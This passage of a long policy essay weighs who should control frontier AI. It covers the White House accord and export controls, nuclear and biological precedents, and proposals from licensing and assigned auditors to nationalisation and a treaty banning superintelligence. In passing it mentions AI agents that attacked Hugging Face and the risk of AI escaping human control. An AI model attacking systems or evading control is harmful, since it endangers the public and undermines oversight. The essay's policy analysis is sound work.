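The Trump administration has also been willing to use the law against a lab's product. US export controls, which limit which foreigners may receive a technology, interrupted Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. The Fable line stayed in competition, since OpenAI was comparing its new model with Anthropic's most powerful Fable model in November. Export controls exist mainly to keep technology away from rival countries, and a model can comply with them while being dangerous at home. So although the episode is good evidence that the federal government can restrain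 a lab when it wants to, it is weak evidence that the government is careful about catastrophes.

The administration chose a voluntary agreement on AI safety. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding. He does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and says nobody can put a brake on its development (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*).

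In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members met the signatories on December 3, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By December 31, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By the end of January, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

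Under these terms, each company hires its own auditor, and its own directors judge whether it has complied. There is no penalty for missing a deadline. Still, SpaceX and Meta signed the accord, which gives it an advantage over a careful lab's example. If SpaceX hires a serious auditor for xAI, the government will have gotten the lowest-scoring American lab to do something that Anthropic's example had not. If a company ignores the December deadline, that would show that a moral obligation has little force.

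### Is it a fair comparison?

Comparing Anthropic with the Trump administration favours the private side, because Anthropic usually scores highest for safety among the labs and the administration is unusually hostile to AI regulation, while comparing xAI with the European Commission would favour the public side. American government also includes courts and states. A federal judge protected Anthropic from part of the Pentagon's retaliation, and California passed a safety law when there was no federal one.

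The labs also get credit more easily than blame, because the public hears about the models they withhold but rarely about when employees asked for a delay and were overruled. Axios reported in August that OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other people with safety or ethics roles had recently left. They may have left for ordinary reasons, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of them had wanted more caution than OpenAI would accept.

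Some labs helped to keep the legal standard low. If a lab lobbies to weaken a bill, then does more than the weakened law requires but less than the original bill would have, it looks more careful than the government even though the public is less protected than it would have been under the original bill. OpenAI comes closest to this. In 2025 it asked for voluntary federal reviews in place of binding state rules, and the accord it signed a year later is also voluntary. The criticism applies less to Anthropic, which opposed the ban on state AI laws and funds a group that campaigns for stronger ones. Lobbying also may not explain all of the administration's reluctance, since Trump might have resisted binding rules anyway.

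The people who chose these precautions can also drop them. In February Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, and in November it delayed its next model. Nobody outside the company could have prevented the first decision or required the second. The same is true of a government when its caution depends on one official, as with Biden's reporting order, which lasted less than 15 months. The EU can repeal its rules only if its Parliament and member states agree, though the postponements it has already made show that such agreement is possible. Precautions written into law generally last longer than those that depend on the discretion of a company or government leader.

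### Refusing to sell and deciding for others

Anthropic was more careful than the Pentagon about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It was also more careful with Mythos Preview than any American law required, and so was OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases are good reasons to reject the claim that labs always choose profit over caution, and to doubt that the present US administration would manage frontier AI more safely if it took over. They provide little evidence about xAI or a future administration.

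They also give the labs less authority than they may seem to. When CBS asked why Americans should trust a chief executive over the federal government, Amodei answered that a private company can choose what to sell and that the Pentagon could have gone to another supplier. This is a good defence of a refusal, since any business is free to decline to build a weapon without a mandate from the public. But it doesn't justify a lab's decision to train a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, because that imposes a risk on people who never dealt with the lab.

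Amodei accepted part of this in the same interview. He said it was "not tenable" in the long term for a private company and the Pentagon to settle such questions by arguing, and that Congress should act. But Congress moves slowly, he said, and somebody had to draw a line in the meantime. That is a reasonable argument for refusing for now, but it weakens the longer labs use it to justify deciding how much risk to take with new models.

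Outside rules can leave a lab free to be more careful than the law requires. Congress could set a minimum standard for training and release and still let a company refuse to supply autonomous weapons. Public ownership would make that refusal much harder. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic in February 2026, Hegseth could have changed the terms of use without asking Amodei.

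## Nuclear, biological and other precedents for state control

The United States has shown that a government can keep a dangerous technology out of private ownership. From 1946 to 1954, no private company could own the material for an atomic bomb, or a plant that could make enough of it to build one. But companies ran most of the government's plants during those years, and public ownership did not prevent an arms race or widespread contamination.

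### What Congress nationalised in 1946

President Harry Truman gave his reasons for a government monopoly on atomic material in a February 1946 letter to Senator Brien McMahon, now held by the Truman Library. He accepted that a monopoly had drawbacks, but thought it would be far more dangerous to let anyone else make or hold material that affected the whole country's safety. He still wanted private firms to develop devices that used atomic energy, because he thought its benefits belonged to the public.

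Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* and made it the owner of all fissile material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Private owners received compensation. The Commission also owned every plant that produced fissile material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It could distribute some material to researchers, but never enough for a weapon, and it had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards.

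The Commission could make weapons only with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. Anyone who passed on secret data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

Congress did not specify who could order an attack. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that people often cite the Act as the only formal legal basis for the president's power to launch nuclear weapons, although it covers only making them and delivering them to the armed forces. Public ownership did not even settle which part of the state would hold the finished bombs. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes a struggle over custody in 1948, which ended with Truman leaving the bombs in civilian hands.

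### Companies in government plants

The army had built the first bombs with the help of companies and universities. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The 1946 Act let the Commission keep using contractors, and General Electric took over Hanford that year. The University of California managed Los Alamos alone until 2006.

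In an early report, the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that its programme needed many talented people and well-managed companies to join, even if that meant setting aside other work.

Contractors had to accept frequent inspections, follow the Commission's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting. The government kept ownership, controlled secrecy, and decided how much to produce and whether to use the weapons, but delegated most of the engineering and daily operation. The state thus held authority over a technology that its contractors often understood better, which is strong evidence against the argument that only an organisation that employs the experts can be in charge.

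The contractors also wanted protection from lawsuits. Ordinary insurers would not cover the risks, so the wartime government often agreed to pay for any damage the contractors caused (Brown, 2021, *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*). The Department of Energy, which now owns the plants, must still give its contractors this kind of promise, called an indemnity. Its limit was $16.6 billion per accident in early 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

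Brown, who wrote for a group of contractors, says the system has worked well and produced only two substantial settlements: about $78 million over a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, and more than $300 million over the Rocky Flats bomb factory in Colorado. But settlements cover only what neighbours won in court and leave out most of the contamination. The FBI raided the government-owned Rocky Flats plant in 1989. Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine.

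An indemnity can make a contractor less careful than an owner would be. A contractor that wrecks a government plant loses mainly its contract and reputation, whereas a power company that wrecks its own reactor loses the reactor. In 1988 Congress added civil and criminal penalties for breaking safety rules. But it refused to let the government recover its payments from contractors at fault, and in 2005 it rejected recovery even for intentional misconduct. If the government bought the labs' models and hired the labs to run them on similar terms, it could weaken one of the few financial reasons the companies now have to be careful.

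### Why Congress let private owners in

By 1954 Congress had less reason to protect a government monopoly. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, which made extreme secrecy obsolete and increased the need for allies, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts*. Republicans, who now led the responsible committee, had always favoured private ownership. When President Dwight Eisenhower signed the new law, he said it would eventually relieve taxpayers of "the enormous cost of the commercial aspects" while protecting the public interest (Eisenhower 1954).

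The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The government kept title to the fuel until 1964, according to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. When Congress gave up that title, it stated that private ownership did not reduce the government's existing power to regulate the material, according to a legal note reprinted by CustomsMobile.

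Companies still hesitated, because one accident could bankrupt them. In a 1978 Supreme Court opinion, Chief Justice Warren Burger recalled that industry representatives had told Congress they would not take part without a limit on their liability. Congress also had a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory. It described a hypothetical reactor accident that killed 3,400 people and caused $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

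The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for one accident at $560 million, or 8% of the damage in that study. Private insurance covered $60 million and the government promised the other $500 million, according to a memo at the Ford Library. Legislators said they wanted to guarantee money for victims and encourage a new industry. They achieved both only in part, since victims of a very large accident would have depended on Congress to vote for more.

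People living near two planned nuclear power plants challenged the cap, and a district judge agreed with them that it encouraged irresponsibility. Burger and his colleagues overturned that ruling. He wrote that the cap did not weaken the detailed licensing process, and that the power company might suffer the largest losses in an accident. An AI lab that wanted a similar cap today could not use the first argument, because American labs need no licence to train or release a model. Congress had required licences for private reactors three years before it capped their owners' liability.

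The industry now carries much more of the cost. Each site must have $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident the owners of all 95 large reactors would contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, raising the total to about $16.3 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety, as each lab would if the labs shared a mutual insurer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to payments of only about $71 million. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

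The Commission had its own conflict of interest, because it was supposed to both promote and police nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and divided its work between separate agencies. Political pressure continued on the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that it has issued new licensing rules and proposed others in response to a 2024 law calling for greater efficiency and to President Trump's executive orders of May 2025. Faster licensing is not necessarily less safe, but this shows that even an old and specialised regulator works within limits that politicians can change.

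### The failed plan for international ownership

In early 1946 some American officials wanted to go further than national ownership. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, for a plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and carry out every dangerous stage of production. Countries could run only the safer activities, under licence. Three of the consultants were executives from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric.

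The consultants did not believe that inspections alone would work. An inspector visiting a national uranium plant would have to judge whether its owners secretly meant to build a bomb. If the international authority alone could run such plants, the discovery of any national plant would prove a violation. The same reasoning could apply to AI data centres, since it is easier to find an unauthorised data centre than to work out what a permitted one is being used for.

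Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

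A more generous offer might not have changed this, because Stalin had already begun a bomb programme. The 1946 Act allowed for an agreement, since any treaty that Congress approved would have overridden conflicting parts of the Act. But neither government had a way to give up an advantage before it trusted the other. The same problem is the main obstacle to a pause in AI development by the United States and China.

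Without an agreement, the states that owned nuclear weapons raced to build more. The American stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1946 to more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile later reached about 40,000. Government leaders, not company shareholders, decided to build these weapons. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither exploded, but a later government review found that a single switch had prevented one of them from detonating.

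Defenders of state custody can point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that no company has ever owned one. They may be right that private ownership would have been worse. But governments had reasons for restraint that do not depend on who owns the weapons, such as fear of retaliation, and those reasons would not prevent an accident.

### Public and private disasters

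| Case | Who ran the site | What happened | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1949 | General Electric, for the US government | Officials deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret test | The government released documents in 1986 |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | The Soviet military | Anthrax leaked and killed at least 66 people | Émigrés told the Western press within months; Russia admitted it in 1992 |
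| Bhopal, 1984 | Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary | Toxic gas killed thousands of people | Within hours |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The Soviet state | A reactor exploded | Swedish monitors detected radiation two days later |

Hanford made plutonium for the government until 1987. It left 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste, dozens of which have probably leaked. The Department of Energy's recent estimates of the remaining clean-up cost start above $300 billion, and the work will take most of this century. The officials who stored the waste cheaply did not pay for the clean-up, so a public agency can also leave the costs of its decisions to others.

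At Chernobyl, the Soviet state designed the reactor, owned it and supervised its safety. Inserting the control rods was supposed to shut the reactor down, but under some conditions it could briefly increase the power. Engineers had seen this at another plant in 1983, but nobody had properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. Thirty-one people died within months, and a group of UN agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. A private company might have hidden the fault too, but the Soviet Union had no independent regulator, court or newspaper that could force the state to reveal it.

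The Soviet biological weapons programme is an even worse precedent for state custody. The Soviet Union was a founding party to the treaty that banned such weapons in 1975, yet secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug organisation. After the Sverdlovsk leak, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

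A state can also stop developing a dangerous weapon. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same, and he later ordered its stocks destroyed. The decision was relatively easy because the United States already had nuclear weapons and biological ones seemed of little military use. It is still a better example of unilateral restraint than any pause by an AI lab so far, since the government gave up an entire category of weapon.

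Bhopal shows how a private owner can fail. The plant made pesticides and stored large amounts of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid that turns easily into gas. Managers had switched off the refrigeration, and other safety equipment was out of service or could not handle the leak. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, but sabotage would not explain why so many safeguards were unavailable. In 1989 the company settled for $470 million, which came to less than $1,000 for each of more than half a million injury claims.

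The Indian government had a stake in the plant, because state-controlled institutions owned about a fifth of the subsidiary. Public authorities had also allowed crowded settlements nearby. Union Carbide had run uranium and weapons plants at Oak Ridge for the American government until earlier in 1984. One of those plants had lost huge quantities of mercury, much of it into the surrounding soil and water, and the government revealed the scale of the loss only in 1983. The company therefore caused serious harm both as a private owner and as a contractor running a public plant.

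These cases cannot show whether governments or companies are safer on average, because governments ran nearly all the nuclear and biological weapons programmes and so had most of the opportunities to fail. They are better evidence about disclosure, since the secret programmes hid their failures for years or decades, while nobody could hide thousands of deaths in the middle of a city.

### Rules that followed the money

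Early genetic engineering provides a milder example of public control. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group feared that the experiments could accidentally create a dangerous microbe. Researchers largely complied, and in February 1975 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, worked out conditions for resuming the experiments.

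The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned those conditions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required stricter containment for experiments judged more dangerous and prohibited a few experiments altogether. But they bound only institutions that took public money. Companies that paid for their own experiments could ignore them, although many said they would comply.

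Congress debated several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to industry, and passed none of them. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and new evidence suggested that the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinance in 1977, which applied to everyone doing such research in the city, whoever paid for it.

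The NIH later relaxed its guidelines, and no known epidemic has resulted from the kind of research they covered. This is good evidence that scientists can agree to a short pause and that a government can regulate an uncertain danger without owning the work. But it is weak evidence that voluntary compliance by companies is enough, because the danger may have been small all along and the scientists who paused in 1974 had much less money at stake than an AI lab does.

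An equivalent rule for AI, attached to research grants, would bind university scientists but not the frontier labs, which rely on investors and customers for funding. Government contracts give officials some influence over a lab, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a lab can refuse the terms and survive.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear bomb needs material that is hard to make and can be counted, so a careful inventory will show if a thief has taken ten kilograms of plutonium. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and that copy can be copied again. A government that owned every American model could still lose control of one after a single theft, and it could not recall a model that people abroad had already downloaded.

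The computer chips and data centres that labs use for training are easier to control than the models. A law for AI could copy the 1946 exemption for facilities too small to make a bomb by covering only data centres above a certain size. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall much from year to year, while better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring a larger number of ordinary businesses under the law.

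Congress also nationalised the nuclear industry before there was much of a private one. Taxpayers had already paid for the wartime plants as part of a project that cost about $2 billion. The frontier labs were built with investors' money, and buying Anthropic alone at its IPO price would cost more than $1 trillion. Public ownership of AI would therefore be much more expensive now than the 1946 Act was, though not legally impossible.

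Nuclear technology had civilian uses too, but the government could control the fissile material without running the rest of the economy. The same AI model can help a student, write software for a bank and find weaknesses in a power company's computers. A public owner would have to serve all those customers, decide which to refuse, or shut the service down. Secrecy would also be harder to maintain than in 1946, when the United States was the only country with a bomb. Researchers in many countries now publish work on AI, and Chinese companies release models that anyone can download.

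Nuclear expertise, like AI expertise, began outside government, though defenders of the labs might expect otherwise. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account of the bomb project, describes how a small group of mostly foreign-born physicists around Leo Szilard pressed for government support and for limits on publication. The state acquired the expertise by hiring scientists and companies, and it could try the same with AI. But in 1939 the physicists needed the government's money, whereas today's labs can raise far more from investors than a government agency is likely to offer.

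The nuclear precedent is therefore most useful as an answer to the claim that Congress could never take charge of a technology it does not fully understand. Congress did so within a year of Hiroshima. Companies did the work, but they did not decide how many bombs to build. Congress later allowed private ownership and kept its power to license the owners. It could take that later approach to AI, requiring licences without buying any labs.

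The precedent gives much less reason to think a publicly owned lab would be safe. American institutions eventually exposed some failures at government plants, as the FBI did at Rocky Flats, but the people living near Hanford waited 37 years to learn about the iodine. A government that owned the most capable AI models could classify its accidents as military secrets, which a private lab cannot do. Outside inspectors would need a legal right to enter its labs and report what they found to someone other than the officials in charge.

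## What critics would put in the labs' place

A person who accepts every charge against the labs still has to choose between regulating them, putting them under public ownership and shutting them down. The right choice depends on what causes the problem. Public ownership makes sense if the cause is private profit. If it is competition, a rule that binds every lab would do more. If nobody can control the technology, a new owner would not help.

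The table compares six proposals with today's private labs on the five tests for a custodian: whether it would suffer from its own failures, can stop, answers to anyone who can overrule it, knows enough, and has the standing to impose the risk.

| Proposal | Tests it could repair | Tests it would leave or worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Measures a lab takes alone | Stopping, slightly | No outsider could overrule the lab |
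| Licensing and compulsory audit | Stopping, overruling, standing | Knowledge, if the auditors are weak or lenient |
| Public ownership of half the shares | Standing; overruling, in part | Stopping, because the public would profit from growth |
| Full nationalisation | Standing with the country's own voters | Knowledge, if staff left; overruling, because the owner would also be the regulator |
| Joint international project | Standing; stopping, if it ended the race | Overruling, if members had vetoes |
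| Treaty ban on superintelligence | Stopping | Existing models would still need a custodian |

None of them does much for the first test, because neither an auditor nor a minister could pay for a $20 trillion disaster.

### What a lab could do without permission

Rosenbacke and colleagues start with measures that a single lab could adopt next week. A lab would publish who can stop a system and how long it takes to build and check one, and would record each important decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Every AI agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. Such a record would not have stopped OpenAI's test on June 27, but the leaders who handled the July outage might have learned from it that the staff on call had let the run continue.

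A lab can fall behind if it builds models faster than it can check them. If it finishes a model every three months and a full check takes four months, a single team will check only three of the four models built in a year. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog "review debt". They want each lab to announce in advance which checks it must complete before it takes the next step.

These measures would make a lab easier to question, but no outsider could overrule it. The paper's next stage is a contract that lets an outside supervisor halt a training run or a release. A common fund would pay the supervisor, and the power to halt would take effect only once enough labs had signed, so that no lab would have to stop alone. A lab could still withdraw when a halt became expensive, so the authors expect a law to follow. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way,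 so they have a stake in the idea. The paper cites fifty older practices in support, such as product recalls and referees. The list is good evidence that societies often create such checks, but not that these would work on AI.

### Licences, and who picks the auditor

A licence would require a lab to get permission before it trained or released a model above some level of capability. This would meet more of the tests than any voluntary measure, because a regulator could refuse permission, rivals would face the same rule, and a legislature would have decided how much risk to accept. But the regulator would need to know enough to judge the model itself, or it would have to trust someone else's judgement.

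One answer is to license private checkers, as the FRONTIER Act would. AI Frontiers explains that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets", and that supporters think competing checkers would understand the technology better than legislators and update their standards faster. Connecticut passed a law this year that sets up a trial program with up to five checkers. A checker's approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

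Developers would usually choose and pay their own checkers, which matters even if every checker is honest. If each checker had a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model and made mistakes independently, a lab that could try five and use any approval would get the model through about 41% of the time. If someone else assigned the checker, the chance would stay at 10%. A lab that already knew which checker was lenient could go straight to that one.

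Assigning the checkers is therefore an easy improvement. A plan in Tech Policy Press would have a common fund select and pay them, so that no checker depended on the company it examined. Fathom promotes the private model, but even its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that checks on catastrophic risks should be compulsory and that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary ones. Fathom leaves open whether there should be one checker or many. Either way, a failed check has to lead to a legal order to stop, because otherwise the checker can only complain.

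### Sanders's plan to take half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own shares in large AI companies. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time 50% tax on these companies, payable in their shares. The tax would cover any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, including companies that reached that size later. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI work within 90 days. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and one seat would go to an expert in AI safety.

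Half the shares would not necessarily let the commission stop a model. Managers and directors make that decision, and shareholders rarely vote on it. In his June article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each company's board, but the summary of his bill mentions only voting shares. With half the seats, the government's directors could block a new data centre by tying the vote, but they would need one more vote to order managers to end a training run.

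Founders could also keep control. At Anthropic, a single share carries 50.1% of the general vote. If the tax took half of the ordinary shares and left that one alone, the public would own half the company but cast only about 25% of the votes. The bill requires companies to hand over shares in exact proportion to those that exist, which is hard to do with a class that has only one share.

The fund would also have a financial reason to avoid delay. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a yearly payout of 5% could give everyone in America more than $1,000. If a pause cut the fund's value by 10%, each person would lose about $100 a year. In the earlier worked example, a $100 billion precaution saved society $200 billion. As half-owner, the public would bear $50 billion of the cost, so a commission that counted everyone's safety would approve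 it. But a commission that looked only at the fund would weigh that $50 billion against a gain of $5 billion and refuse, for the same reason as a private owner. Under the bill, commissioners must promote both public safety and financial solvency, but the summary doesn't specify which comes first.

The payout could also gradually reduce the public's voting power. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold 5% of its shares each year to cover the payout, its 50% stake would fall to about 30% in ten years.

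Sanders's main justification is that companies trained their models on the work of millions of people, who deserve something in return. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) defends this reasoning. The argument is stronger for sharing the money than for taking over safety decisions, since it would apply equally to a perfectly safe lab.

The plan would also face a legal challenge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that it violates the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Courts would have to decide whether calling the plan a tax makes a difference. In June, Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

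### Taking over the whole company

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news site Zeteo, where he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. When readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, and suggested using the Defense Production Act.

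That law lets a president make companies put defence orders first. It originally also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Nationalising the labs would therefore probably require a new law, and taking them without payment would face the same constitutional objection as Sanders's tax.

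Ackerman's column begins with a bill Anthropic has drafted that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. A threshold for blocking a release doesn't by itself make smaller harms legal, but he is right that a company with a product to sell should not choose the threshold. A state-owned lab would need one too, and the officials who set it would also be in charge of the product.

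A milder proposal is to wait for the labs to fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors give up on them. A failed lab would cost much less than $1 trillion, but its private owners would have made every decision until then, including those made while running out of money.

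Nationalisation would remove pressure from shareholders and give the lab's leaders a mandate from American voters. The lab might still lose its experts, because the government could not make researchers stay. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Altman has said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

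### The objection to a state owner

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that governments could "weaponize" AI against their own citizens. Unlike a company, a state can prosecute people as well as refuse to serve them. He points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. Officials with a stake in a lab could similarly press it to change its models' answers about them. This objection to nationalisation is serious and more than theoretical, since the Pentagon has tried to dictate how it could use Claude.

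Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* objects that nobody knows which companies will matter. Facebook once looked permanent, but the share of American teenagers using it fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. The article argues that regulating Facebook as a public utility might have protected it from that decline. That uncertainty is a good reason not to buy particular companies, but it is a weaker objection to a safety rule, which could apply to whichever company built a dangerous model.

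Politicians may not take a longer view than shareholders. If the risk of a disaster is 2% a year, a four-year presidential term has about a 92% chance of ending without one. A president who skipped an expensive precaution would probably be out of office before any disaster that resulted.

Many critics argue that governments can oversee a company without owning it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a state cannot credibly be a lab's shareholder, customer and regulator at once unless it keeps those roles separate. He would allow a public stake only if a separate fund held it with little or no voting power, and would leave safety to general laws enforced by independent regulators. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. Kalash thinks a small stake like that could protect the company politically, because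 a government that profits from a company may be slower to investigate it.

Even Thierer, who dislikes licensing, prefers generally applicable regulations to state ownership. The objection to state ownership therefore does not defeat the case for outside rules. However, a licensing agency also has coercive power, which a president could abuse by delaying permits for a lab he disliked. Courts and fixed criteria would limit that abuse more easily than they could limit a government owner's private instructions.

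### Joint projects and an international agency

Some proposals would merge the labs' work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagined in 2024 that Washington would bring the labs and the largest cloud companies into a voluntary consortium as AI approached superintelligence, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*. This could end the race between American labs, but the national security purpose he gave it would encourage secrecy and might intensify the race with China.

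An international project would have a stronger claim to act for the people at risk, and could end the race between countries if all the leading ones joined. But those countries would have to share an advantage that each regards as military, and the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy failed over this problem. If members had vetoes, one government could keep the others from stopping a dangerous model.

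An agency that checked national labs would require less of governments. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed creating one. It also summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and the EU's members to open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing and audits. These countries could begin without American consent, which is useful because President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But a lab could avoid their rules by keeping a model for its own use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale anywhere.

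### A treaty against superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence, first at home and then by treaty. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, he argued that inspectors could enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Satellites can see the data centres. Countries in the agreement could use sanctions and export controls against anyone who broke it.

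A ban on superintelligence would remove the need to find a fit custodian for it, but somebody would still have to oversee the powerful models that remained legal. Regulators would also have to define the forbidden system before anyone had built one. They would probably limit computing power instead, and Miotti admits that better methods could make such a limit useless. If the electricity needed halved every year, a project that required a 1,000-megawatt data centre today would need about 31 megawatts in five years, and would be much harder to spot.

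Diplomacy is slow as well. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that this was the 14th year of talk. The talks suggest that a ban on superintelligence would take a long time to negotiate, but they don't prove that one is impossible. Armies want autonomous weapons because they expect to control them, whereas Miotti argues that no country would benefit from a superintelligence that nobody controlled, but a government that expected to control it would see no reason to sign.

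The labs' critics disagree about what should replace them. Ackerman wants the public to take AI away from its owners, while Miotti wants nobody to build superintelligence, whoever owns the lab. Sanders wants partial public ownership and a slowdown. He has called for a moratorium on new data centres and says Americans must be able to "slow it down", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*. But his proposed fund would pay voters more as the companies grew, which would give voters a reason to oppose the slowdown.
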